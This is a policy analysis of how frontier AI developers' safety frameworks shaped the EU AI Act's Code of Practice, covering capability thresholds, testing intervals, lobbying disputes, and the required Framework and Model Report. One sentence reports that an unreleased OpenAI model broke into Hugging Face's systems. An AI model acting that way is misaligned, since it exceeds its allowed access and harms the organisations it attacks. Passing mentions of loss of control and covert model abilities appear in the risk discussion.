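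To leave a safety margin, Anthropic wanted its tests to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. With a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that had just passed could not reach that level before the next test. However, Anthropic never designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and in October 2024 it acknowledged that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. One round of tests had also been three days late. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing had made the tests worse.

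Google DeepMind now carries out its main assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. It sets the alert thresholds for its "early warning evaluations" below the critical thresholds, so that a warning comes before the next full assessment is due. Anthropic's margin serves the same purpose, but Google DeepMind can also draw on expert judgement to set the alert.

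At all three companies, the people who decide whether a threshold has been reached work for the company or sit on its board. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based. Google DeepMind lets an internal "governance function" skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Of the three, Anthropic gives outsiders the largest role. Since April 2026, it has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports, and has required the Trust to approve the reviewers. The reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning but do not decide whether it releases the model.

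### How governments adopted the idea

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 and asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. A few days before the summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. Many leading companies had already committed in July 2023 to six of the guide's nine processes, including testing and security, but not to the first, "responsible capability scaling". By including that process, the government recommended the basic design of Anthropic's policy, published five weeks earlier, to the rest of the industry.

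The guide listed seven practices. Developers would:

- assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring them;
- set risk thresholds in advance;
- commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remained;
- adapt safeguards to each stage of development and deployment;
- prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold without those safeguards;
- share details of their assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies;
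- set up internal accountability and external verification.

Parts of the UK government's guide were more demanding than what companies were doing. The government wanted thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also suggested consulting outsiders about where to set them, since the public would bear much of the risk. But it did not require any of this. It called the guide a "potential menu" and warned that some practices might prove technically infeasible.

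The guide also changed the meaning of a threshold. Anthropic's levels were based mainly on what a model could do, while the government asked developers to limit the risk they would accept, which also depends on safeguards and circumstances. The same model poses less risk behind good filters than it would if anyone could download it. A developer can test a model's abilities, but to estimate risk it also has to judge who might misuse the model and whether its safeguards would stop them.

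At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including American, Chinese, South Korean, French and Emirati firms, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout development and to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not do so.

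Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies agreed to assign internal responsibility for their frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The promises were voluntary, and there was no regulator to check compliance and no penalty for breaking them. They mattered because they set a public deadline for developers that did not yet have a framework.

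Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025, four more companies had joined the summit's commitments, making twenty, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The summit probably encouraged many of the nine newer frameworks, though some companies might have written one anyway.

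The companies that kept the Seoul promise are not the same as those that signed the EU's Code. Meta had published a framework but refused to sign the Code. Mistral signed without having published one, so it had no existing public document to update into the Framework the Code requires.

### What the published frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

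| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

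All twelve frameworks share the elements that any risk policy would probably have, such as accountability and regular updates. Fewer include the parts that make up the conditional logic. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon lacks only the conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds in METR's count, so their documents are better described as general risk policies.

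METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was, so a firm promise to stop training and a vague intention to consider stopping can both count. The comparison covers Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and presents some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that it cannot promise to follow alone.

The frameworks are more alike in the dangers they cover than in their procedures. Eleven of the twelve, all but Cohere's, cover biological weapons. Eleven also cover cyberattacks, if Cohere's coverage of malware counts. Six cover the automation of AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's frameworks list manipulation.

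Their biological thresholds are also often similar. G42's concerns a person with "only introductory biology experience", and Magic's concerns a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. OpenAI's concerns "novice" actors with a basic technical background. Microsoft has four levels, and its High level includes meaningful help for someone with a science education who wants to make a known weapon. This much similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. The companies could read one another's policies and may have consulted the same biosecurity experts.

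OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure the danger against different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with what would happen without generative AI. A baseline that included today's freely available models would make each new model look less dangerous, because an attacker could already get much of the same help elsewhere. Leaving those models out avoids this, but the threshold then no longer measures what one company's release adds to the danger.

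Companies also drew on government work. Google DeepMind lists the UK's 2023 guide among the work that informed its framework, along with METR's research and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. By the time the EU's drafters started work, the companies' approach already combined ideas from a non-profit, several developers and at least one government.

### The versions in force in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Google DeepMind's current framework is version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, which added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that can arise below the critical thresholds.

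OpenAI is replacing the current version of its Preparedness Framework, version 2, which dates from April 2025. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had halted one kind of training for two weeks, was keeping its largest planned training run on hold and had begun rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this to mean that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

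This is a clear case of a developer interrupting its work in line with the conditional logic, but it is less certain how much the framework caused the interruption. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security regardless of its framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

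The framework versions relevant to the Code's origins are those in force when it appeared in July 2025: Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

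## How did the developers' ideas reach the EU's law and code?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not name any. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists more than a dozen. Some were familiar from the Digital Services Act, and others came from the debate about the most advanced models.

### Two kinds of risk in Recital 110

The first sentence of *Recital 110*, as published on the European Commission's site, covers major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, public health and safety, democratic processes, public and economic security, and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Much of this resembles Article 34 of the DSA, which requires platforms to assess the spread of illegal content and effects on elections, public security and public health.

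The wording is also close. Three of the four categories in the DSA's Article 34 begin with "any actual or foreseeable negative effects", and the recital uses the phrase twice, adding only the word "reasonably". This shared wording is better evidence than the laws' similar structure that legislators drew on the DSA's systemic-risk duty. The recital's mention of major accidents has no counterpart in the DSA, though EU rules on chemical plants use the term.

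According to the second sentence, these risks grow "with model capabilities and model reach", which combines the AI Act's focus on capability with the DSA's focus on audience size. Most of the other factors it lists are specific to models, such as how autonomously a model acts, which tools it can use, how its provider releases it and whether users can remove its guardrails.

In the third sentence, legislators attribute another list of risks to "international approaches". The list starts with misuse and loss of control and ends with chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

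| Risk in Recital 110 | In the DSA's list? | In international texts on advanced AI from 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to democratic processes | Yes | Yes |
| Illegal content | Yes | Only marginally |
| False content | Indirectly, through elections and civic debate | Yes, as disinformation |
| Discrimination | Yes, as a fundamental right | Yes |
| Loss of control over a model | No | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
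| Offensive cyber capabilities | No | Yes |
| Models that control physical systems | No | Yes |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | No | Yes |

Nearly all of the recital's third sentence comes from two documents from the same week in 2023. The Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries signed at the British summit on 1 November, contains the recital's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" word for word. The other document is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries published on 30 October as part of the Hiroshima Process.

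After its opening words on misuse and control, the recital lists the risks in the G7's Hiroshima code in the same order. The last is an event that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The phrase "an entire domain activity" is not natural English, and it also appears in the Hiroshima code, which makes independent drafting very unlikely.

Developers were directly involved in a predecessor to the G7 list. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems and self-replication. The G7 repeated most of that list and added other dangers, including threats to democratic values.

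The developers' concerns therefore reached EU law through at least one intergovernmental text, before most developers had published a framework. The list of dangers wasn't theirs alone, because the companies had agreed it with the US government and outside researchers had raised many of the same dangers. The recital lists only the dangers, without setting capability thresholds or linking any danger to particular safeguards.

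The Hiroshima code inspired Recital 110 of the AI Act, but the Commission had proposed the Act two years before the G7 began the Hiroshima Process. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a CSIS commentary on the first draft of the Code, the policy researcher Laura Caroli therefore overstates the influence when she writes that the Act "itself is inspired by" the Hiroshima code.

### What "international approaches" allowed the drafters to use

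Article 56(1) repeats the phrase as an instruction. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The code's drafters had to consider such approaches but could depart from them, and the Act does not define "international approaches".

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) interprets international approaches broadly, including standards and metrics from standard-setting bodies and from AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A single company's policy is not obviously an international approach, but the preamble gave the drafters another basis for considering company policies. The European Commission's *Recital 116* says codes should "reflect the state of the art". In late 2024, much of the practical experience of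 testing models for dangerous abilities was inside the companies, so the drafters had good reason to read what the companies had published.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, cites the Hiroshima code in explaining how the drafters chose the risks that every signatory must assess. One consideration was whether "major international frameworks and guidance" sufficiently recognised a risk. The drafters' first example was the Hiroshima code, and the other three were the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, a United Nations advisory body's interim report and an OECD paper.

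The G7 may also have contributed to the idea of a written safety policy. When the drafters introduced the Safety and Security Framework, they cited Recital 114 of the AI Act in support, which recommends "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes". In its Hiroshima code, the G7 asks developers for such policies in similar terms, so the requirement to have some written policy could have come from governments rather than companies. But the Hiroshima code has no equivalent of the central feature of the companies' frameworks, capability levels with safeguards attached to each.

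### The people who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, nine of them for the three groups on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation, which covered model safeguards and security. Marietje Schaake's group dealt with governance inside the companies.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote in their opening statement to the European Commission's second draft that the AI Office had chosen them for their expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests". In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

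Some of the drafters already knew the field's earlier attempts at regulation very well. Bengio chaired the international scientific report that the second draft cites. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair in Schaake's group, came from the research organisation GovAI. Drafters with such backgrounds could introduce the reasoning behind company frameworks without any company suggesting it, but their careers show only that they knew the ideas, not who proposed a particular clause.

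According to CSIS, the AI Office initially planned to work behind closed doors but opened the process after public and political pressure. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds of attendees were individual experts and academics, 21% were from industry and only 4% were from model providers. Other countries' AI Safety Institutes and bodies such as the OECD could observe.

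The drafters had received about 430 submissions before they published the first draft on 14 November. Participants then had two weeks to comment and sent 354 responses. The second draft drew another 336. The drafters published a third draft in March 2025 and the final Code in July.

Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, in effect a fifth group. Caroli predicted in November 2024 that "the true, unfiltered interactions" would take place there, because the other groups included so few providers and it was providers who would carry out the rules.

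### What changed from draft to draft

The first draft of the code already contained the main features of the company frameworks. Each signatory would adopt a Safety and Security Framework and sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", very close to what companies had promised in Seoul six months earlier. Signatories would also estimate when they would develop a model that showed signs of such risks.

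The drafters suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model assessed to have capability X would need a set of safeguards Y, with performance indicators Z to guide them. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks use the same reasoning. The DSA has no equivalent, since a platform's duties do not change when its algorithm acquires a particular ability.

The drafters were also looking for practices they could adopt. Next to the provision on tiers, they asked participants, "Is there already a nascent standard or a consensus forming?"

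Each draft opens with a statement of what had informed it, and the wording changed in small ways:

- In November 2024 the drafters named research on AI governance, international approaches, EU codes "such as the Code of Practice on Disinformation" and the experience of working group members.
- In December they kept all of these and added "industry best practice" and the expertise of providers.
- In March 2025 they kept the industry sources and no longer mentioned the Disinformation Code.

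The drafters' most explicit link to the EU's platform policy was the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement under which platforms and advertisers promise to act against false information. Like the early drafts, that code combines commitments and measures with performance indicators. This similarity is modest evidence of borrowing, since Article 56 of the AI Act, which itself follows the DSA, already mentions commitments, measures and key performance indicators.

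The drafters proposed dozens of indicators in the second draft, such as a target that half of the evaluations used for the highest risk tier should be reproduced. They dropped all of the indicators in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told participants not to expect any in the final version. The indicators were the part of the drafts that most resembled the Disinformation Code, and they disappeared at about the same time as the reference to that code, while the Framework and its tiers stayed.

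The clearest reference to company policies is in Measure 4.6 of the second draft, which required signatories to keep their Frameworks at the state of the art, "taking into account other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available". Because the Code was still being drafted, no signatory had yet written a Framework under it. The publicly available policies were largely the ones that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers had written for themselves. The drafters evidently saw these policies as very similar to the Frameworks they were asking for.

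The second draft also points to another influence, because the drafters explained that they revised the steps of risk assessment mainly to "align closely with existing standards in risk management". Many industries use the same sequence, in which a company identifies a risk, analyses it and then evaluates whether it is acceptable. Company frameworks do not explain these steps well, though they do explain the capability tiers that the drafters attached to them.

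The drafters recorded at least one change made in response to comments. The first draft would have required a signatory's report on a model to match the material its staff had used to decide whether to release it. Some respondents objected that company lawyers might then insist on approving research before it began. The drafters removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the release decision. They did not say who had objected, so it is unclear whether a provider prompted the change.

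### A trace in the testing intervals

To set how often a company should test a model during training, the first draft relied on the idea of continuous assessment, which the drafters later called generic. In Measure 6.2 of the second draft, they proposed fixed milestones instead. One example was a new assessment at "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute", with wider gaps early in training and narrower ones towards the end.

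The ends of that range match the intervals in OpenAI's first framework (twofold) and Anthropic's (fourfold). Google DeepMind's sixfold interval lies outside it.

The drafters very likely took this example from the companies, directly or through someone who had read their policies. Those policies had been public for a year, and the example matches them in its unit (effective compute), in testing at fixed multiples, and in both limits of the range. Two and four are round numbers that drafters could have picked without help, so the unit is stronger evidence. The AI Act does not use effective compute, and its threshold leaves out improvements in algorithms. A drafter working from the Act alone would probably have written a rule about training compute, and would have had no particular reason to stop at a factor of four.

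The same measure contains a second, weaker similarity. If results suggested that a model was approaching a high tier and might cross it before the next milestone, the signatory had to collect more evidence first. Anthropic's safety margin and Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations address the same problem, that a model may become dangerous between two tests. Any careful engineer might see that problem, so this similarity adds little to the evidence from the matching intervals. A third possible match is reassessment at least every six months once a model is in use. Anthropic had moved to a six-month interval two months earlier, but half a year is a common period in many kinds of rules, so this match adds even less.

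The final text omits the numbers. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable trigger points during a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or other factors. Under Measure 1.1, they describe and justify their choice in the Framework. They must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market and in certain later situations.

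For example, a company that increases effective compute tenfold during a training run would test three times if it tested at every doubling, but only once if it tested at every fourfold increase. Under the final Code, it could instead test once a month, regardless of effective compute, provided it could justify the schedule to the AI Office.

The companies' own experience may have been a reason not to set a fixed number. Anthropic had admitted in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict the safety margin its interval was meant to protect. Later edits removed the evidence of this borrowing, so comparing only the final Code with the company frameworks would not reveal it.

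### What industry wanted to remove

Member states had a say through their representatives on the AI Board, so much of the lobbying took place in national capitals. Google's entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), lists six papers on the Code that the company sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. Google sent one of them, a 102-page paper, to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft.

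Two other papers from the same register, neither of which names its author, detail industry's objections. The earlier one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objects to several demands as too prescriptive, including a commitment of a fixed percentage of engineering hours and detailed rules for protecting stored model weights. It asks the drafters to remove a requirement for six-monthly reports on whether a company was following its Framework and whether the Framework was adequate. It also opposes giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, engineering support and computing budgets.

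The other paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, goes further on outside scrutiny. It asks for external assessment to be voluntary, on the ground that Recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing. Among its other requests are to:

- take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, because it depends on the finished product more than on the model;
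- remove an early report on each model, due four weeks after notification, when training would often still be under way;
- drop the detailed qualifications, such as a PhD, for the staff who evaluate models;
- limit tests in several languages to those the provider claims to support;
- limit incident reports to confirmed serious incidents and leave out "near-misses".

The papers contain hardly any objections to the provisions that came from company frameworks. Neither proposes abolishing the Framework or its tiers, and neither mentions the compute intervals. The earlier paper even proposes replacing six-monthly reporting with updates to the Framework and to the reports on each model. Most of the complaints concern what the drafters had added, especially outside evaluators and deadlines. This fits the view that companies could accept a legal version of their own policies but resisted the parts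 that took decisions away from them.

Industry did not get everything it asked for. The final text still includes harmful manipulation among the four specified risks and still refers to independent external evaluations. The drafters went further on performance indicators than the earlier paper, which had proposed only a simpler set.

### The dispute over privileged access

On 30 April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving large technology companies structural advantages. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous, and describes two very different kinds of participation.

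Model providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were American companies. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, never received the promised minutes. In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society organisations had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

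The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone involved had an equal chance to contribute through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

The second part of that reply is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's documents. The second and third drafts both list workshops for providers. When the Commission published the third draft, it offered model providers dedicated workshops, a channel that others lacked. The chairs still only planned to invite civil society and companies that build on the models.

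It is less clear whether this was improper, because Article 56(3) says the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academia "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement may have been a compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society without being obliged to and gave providers direct access in return. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true of the numbers in the plenary but not of access to the chairs.

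The campaign groups' strongest evidence that access or lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and it became one in the third draft. The timing suggests that the companies influenced the change, but other respondents or the drafters' own reading of the Act may have prompted it instead.

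The same report also raises doubts about the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera, another member of the consortium, belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers. The third member, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies as paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. According to the groups' own sources, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This gave them some influence over what the drafters read, but it is very different from writing the provisions.

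Later in June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that access had become more unequal as the work neared its end. They wrote that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and saw the latest text when others could not. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, which gives the allegation some weight, but the article cites no specific meetings or documents to support it.

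They also noted that companies could gain influence outside the workshops. The Commission wanted well-known companies to sign the Code, so a company could gain concessions by threatening not to. Meta's chief lobbyist had said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. By then, the Framework, the tiers and the "if-then" logic had been in the text since the previous November, before providers had a draft they could threaten to reject.

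## What do the required Framework and Model Report take from company documents, and what do they add?

The final Code requires each signatory to write two kinds of document. A Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company manages severe risks across all its models. In a Model Report, the company applies the Framework to one model and explains to the AI Office why it considers that model's risks acceptable. The Framework's forerunners are the developers' own safety policies. The Model Report is closer to a system card, the document of test results that developers publish alongside a new model.

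### The Framework beside the company policies

In a statement on the Code, Anthropic wrote that the required Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". A company about to accept a rule has a reason to present it as its own idea, so the claim needs checking against the Code's text, which Samwald and colleagues published in July 2025.

| Final Code | Closest company precedent by July 2025 | What the drafters changed |
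|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers defined by capability (Measure 4.1) | Capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them |
| Safeguards planned for each tier (1.1) | Safeguards attached to each threshold | A high-level description is enough |
| Lighter tests at trigger points (1.1, 1.2) | Tests at fixed increases in effective compute | Each company chooses its trigger points and justifies them |
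| Proceeding only if risks are acceptable (4.2) | Promises not to train or release a model without safeguards | The rule also covers use, and a company may have to withdraw a released model |
| Estimated date of the next tier (1.1) | Informal forecasts inside companies | Written estimates, with assumptions and uncertainties |
| Check on adequacy and adherence (1.3) | A roughly yearly outside review at Anthropic | At least every 12 months for every signatory, which can do the check itself |
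| Changelog (1.3) | Anthropic's record of changes to its policy | Compulsory for every update |
| Unredacted access for the AI Office (1.4) | None | New |

The tiers are capability thresholds, since Measure 4.1 requires companies to define them "in terms of model capabilities". A company may add other criteria, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For most risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but it must use tiers for the four specified risks. This makes the companies' own method compulsory even for harmful manipulation, which few company frameworks covered.

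METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers to adapt, notes that the Code prescribes neither the definitions of tiers nor the safeguards that go with them. A company can therefore move an existing threshold into its Framework almost unchanged. The template similarly bases its biological tier on the conclusions of three developers that their models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) might have reached the companies' own thresholds. A new model with similar scores on biology tests would count as reaching METR's tier unless better evidence showed otherwise.

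Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin, which Anthropic had introduced in a narrower form. Instead of Anthropic's sixfold gap in effective compute, the drafters required the margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. This requirement is more thorough than Anthropic's but harder to check.

The Code is vaguer about safeguards than some of the company policies it draws on. Anthropic's policy names specific protections for each threshold, while a Framework needs only a "high-level description" of what the company would do at each tier. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* recommended that providers map capability thresholds to named responses. This mapping was the central idea of the original company frameworks, and GovAI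 still listed it among its five priorities 15 months after the Code appeared.

Some of the Code's detail on security seems to come from a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, rather than from company documents or EU law. The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers a company must plan for as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND's report describes one of its classes of attacker in nearly the same words, but gives the budget in dollars. The Code names the report elsewhere as relevant guidance, and Anthropic uses RAND's security levels in its own policy. Where the Code and a company policy agree on security, both may therefore have followed RAND.

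Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing a model, offering it on the market or using it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must strengthen safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies made the same basic promise in Seoul. Withdrawal and recall are product-safety terms for dealing with a model found to be too dangerous after its release, a situation that the early company policies covered less. The measure has no separate step for pausing a training run, though the ban on proceeding with development implies one.

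The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares Measure 4.1 with the frameworks of five developers. The comparison is convenient but a poor guide to what influenced the Code, because the versions from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all appeared after it. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are early enough to have influenced the Code.

### Forecasts, yearly checks and access for the regulator

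For each risk that has tiers, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it must explain its assumptions.

Company policies match this requirement only in part. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed forecasting among its tasks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force when the Code appeared, had staff forecast informally whether a model's test results would improve before the next round of testing. Both companies made these provisions to plan their own work, and neither undertook to give a regulator a date. Neither the DSA nor product-safety law, which deals with existing products, has an equivalent. The companies' internal forecasts are the nearest known precedent, but the drafters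 could also have realized on their own that a regulator would want advance warning.

A company that expects trouble next year could make this kind of forecast useless by publishing a range so wide that nobody could later show it was wrong. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission has discussed the estimates with the Code's signatories and is considering aggregate forecasts for the whole industry, which would make an outlying estimate easier to spot. Digital Watch calls the estimates a proposal, but they have been part of the Code since July 2025.

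At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a signatory must also check whether its Framework is adequate for its current models and those it expects over the following year. In the same check, it must record any times it failed to follow the Framework and why, and plan remedies if this could happen again. A serious incident or a major change in how it develops models can require an earlier check.

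Anthropic had done something like this voluntarily when it disclosed that a round of tests was late, and its policy called for an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The Code extends the check to every signatory but does not require an outsider to carry it out. It also does not require the company to send the result to the AI Office routinely, because Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates. The yearly check is considerably less demanding than the six-monthly reports that industry had opposed.

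Every update to a Framework needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Anthropic's policy has its own changelog, with entries going back to September 2023. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A signatory that revised its Framework at that rate would have to explain its changes to the AI Office about once a month.

A company must send the AI Office each version of its Framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it, which means approving it under the company's own procedures. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Under a voluntary policy, a company could decide what to publish and when.

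The glossary ties these requirements to the industry's own standards. A Framework must be "state-of-the-art", which means going beyond best practice, and "best practice" means whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks. The minimum therefore rises for all providers as their methods improve. But this definition does little to make them address a problem they all neglect, and the AI Office would have to rely on other parts of the Code for that.

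### From system cards to Model Reports

System cards developed from "model cards", short descriptions of a model's purpose and performance that a group of researchers, mostly at Google, proposed in 2018. In March 2023, OpenAI published a much longer document with GPT-4 and called it a system card. It described dangers that testers had found and what the company had done about them. Anthropic published its first safety policy six months later, so reporting on dangerous abilities is older than the frameworks.

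A system card mainly reports test results to the public. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were also writing internal reports that argued for a decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compiled a Capability Report on whether a model was still safely below a threshold. If it was not, they wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the company's protections were good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, reports with almost the same names went to its Safety Advisory Group.

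The Model Report in Commitment 7 combines the two. It contains evidence of the kind found in a system card, organised around an argument for release like the one in the internal reports. The main contents are:

- a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
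- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an explanation of how testers drew out the model's abilities and scored it;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or reasons why no outside evaluator took part in the tests;
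- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The Model Report must say under what conditions the company's justification would fail, which goes beyond an ordinary system card. If a company states that its case depends on a filter blocking nearly all dangerous requests, the AI Office knows to ask about that filter later. If any of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report.

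The closest public counterpart to the justification is the risk report that Anthropic began publishing in 2026. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert abilities than the company believes. It covers all the company's models at one date, whereas a Model Report normally covers one model. It appeared a year after the Code, so the drafters cannot have used it as a template.

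Random samples stop a company from choosing only its most reassuring examples, but five is a small number. If a model gave a dangerous answer in one test run out of twenty, five random samples would include such an answer less than a quarter of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must also supply any run that materially affected its understanding of a risk.

### Deadlines, updates and what the public sees

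A company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, much as developers publish system cards at release. The drafters dropped the earlier deadline that industry had opposed. The company may remove only what national security law requires it to remove. It can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks. During that time, the AI Office may have the argument for release but not all the evidence, while the public is already using the model. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release.

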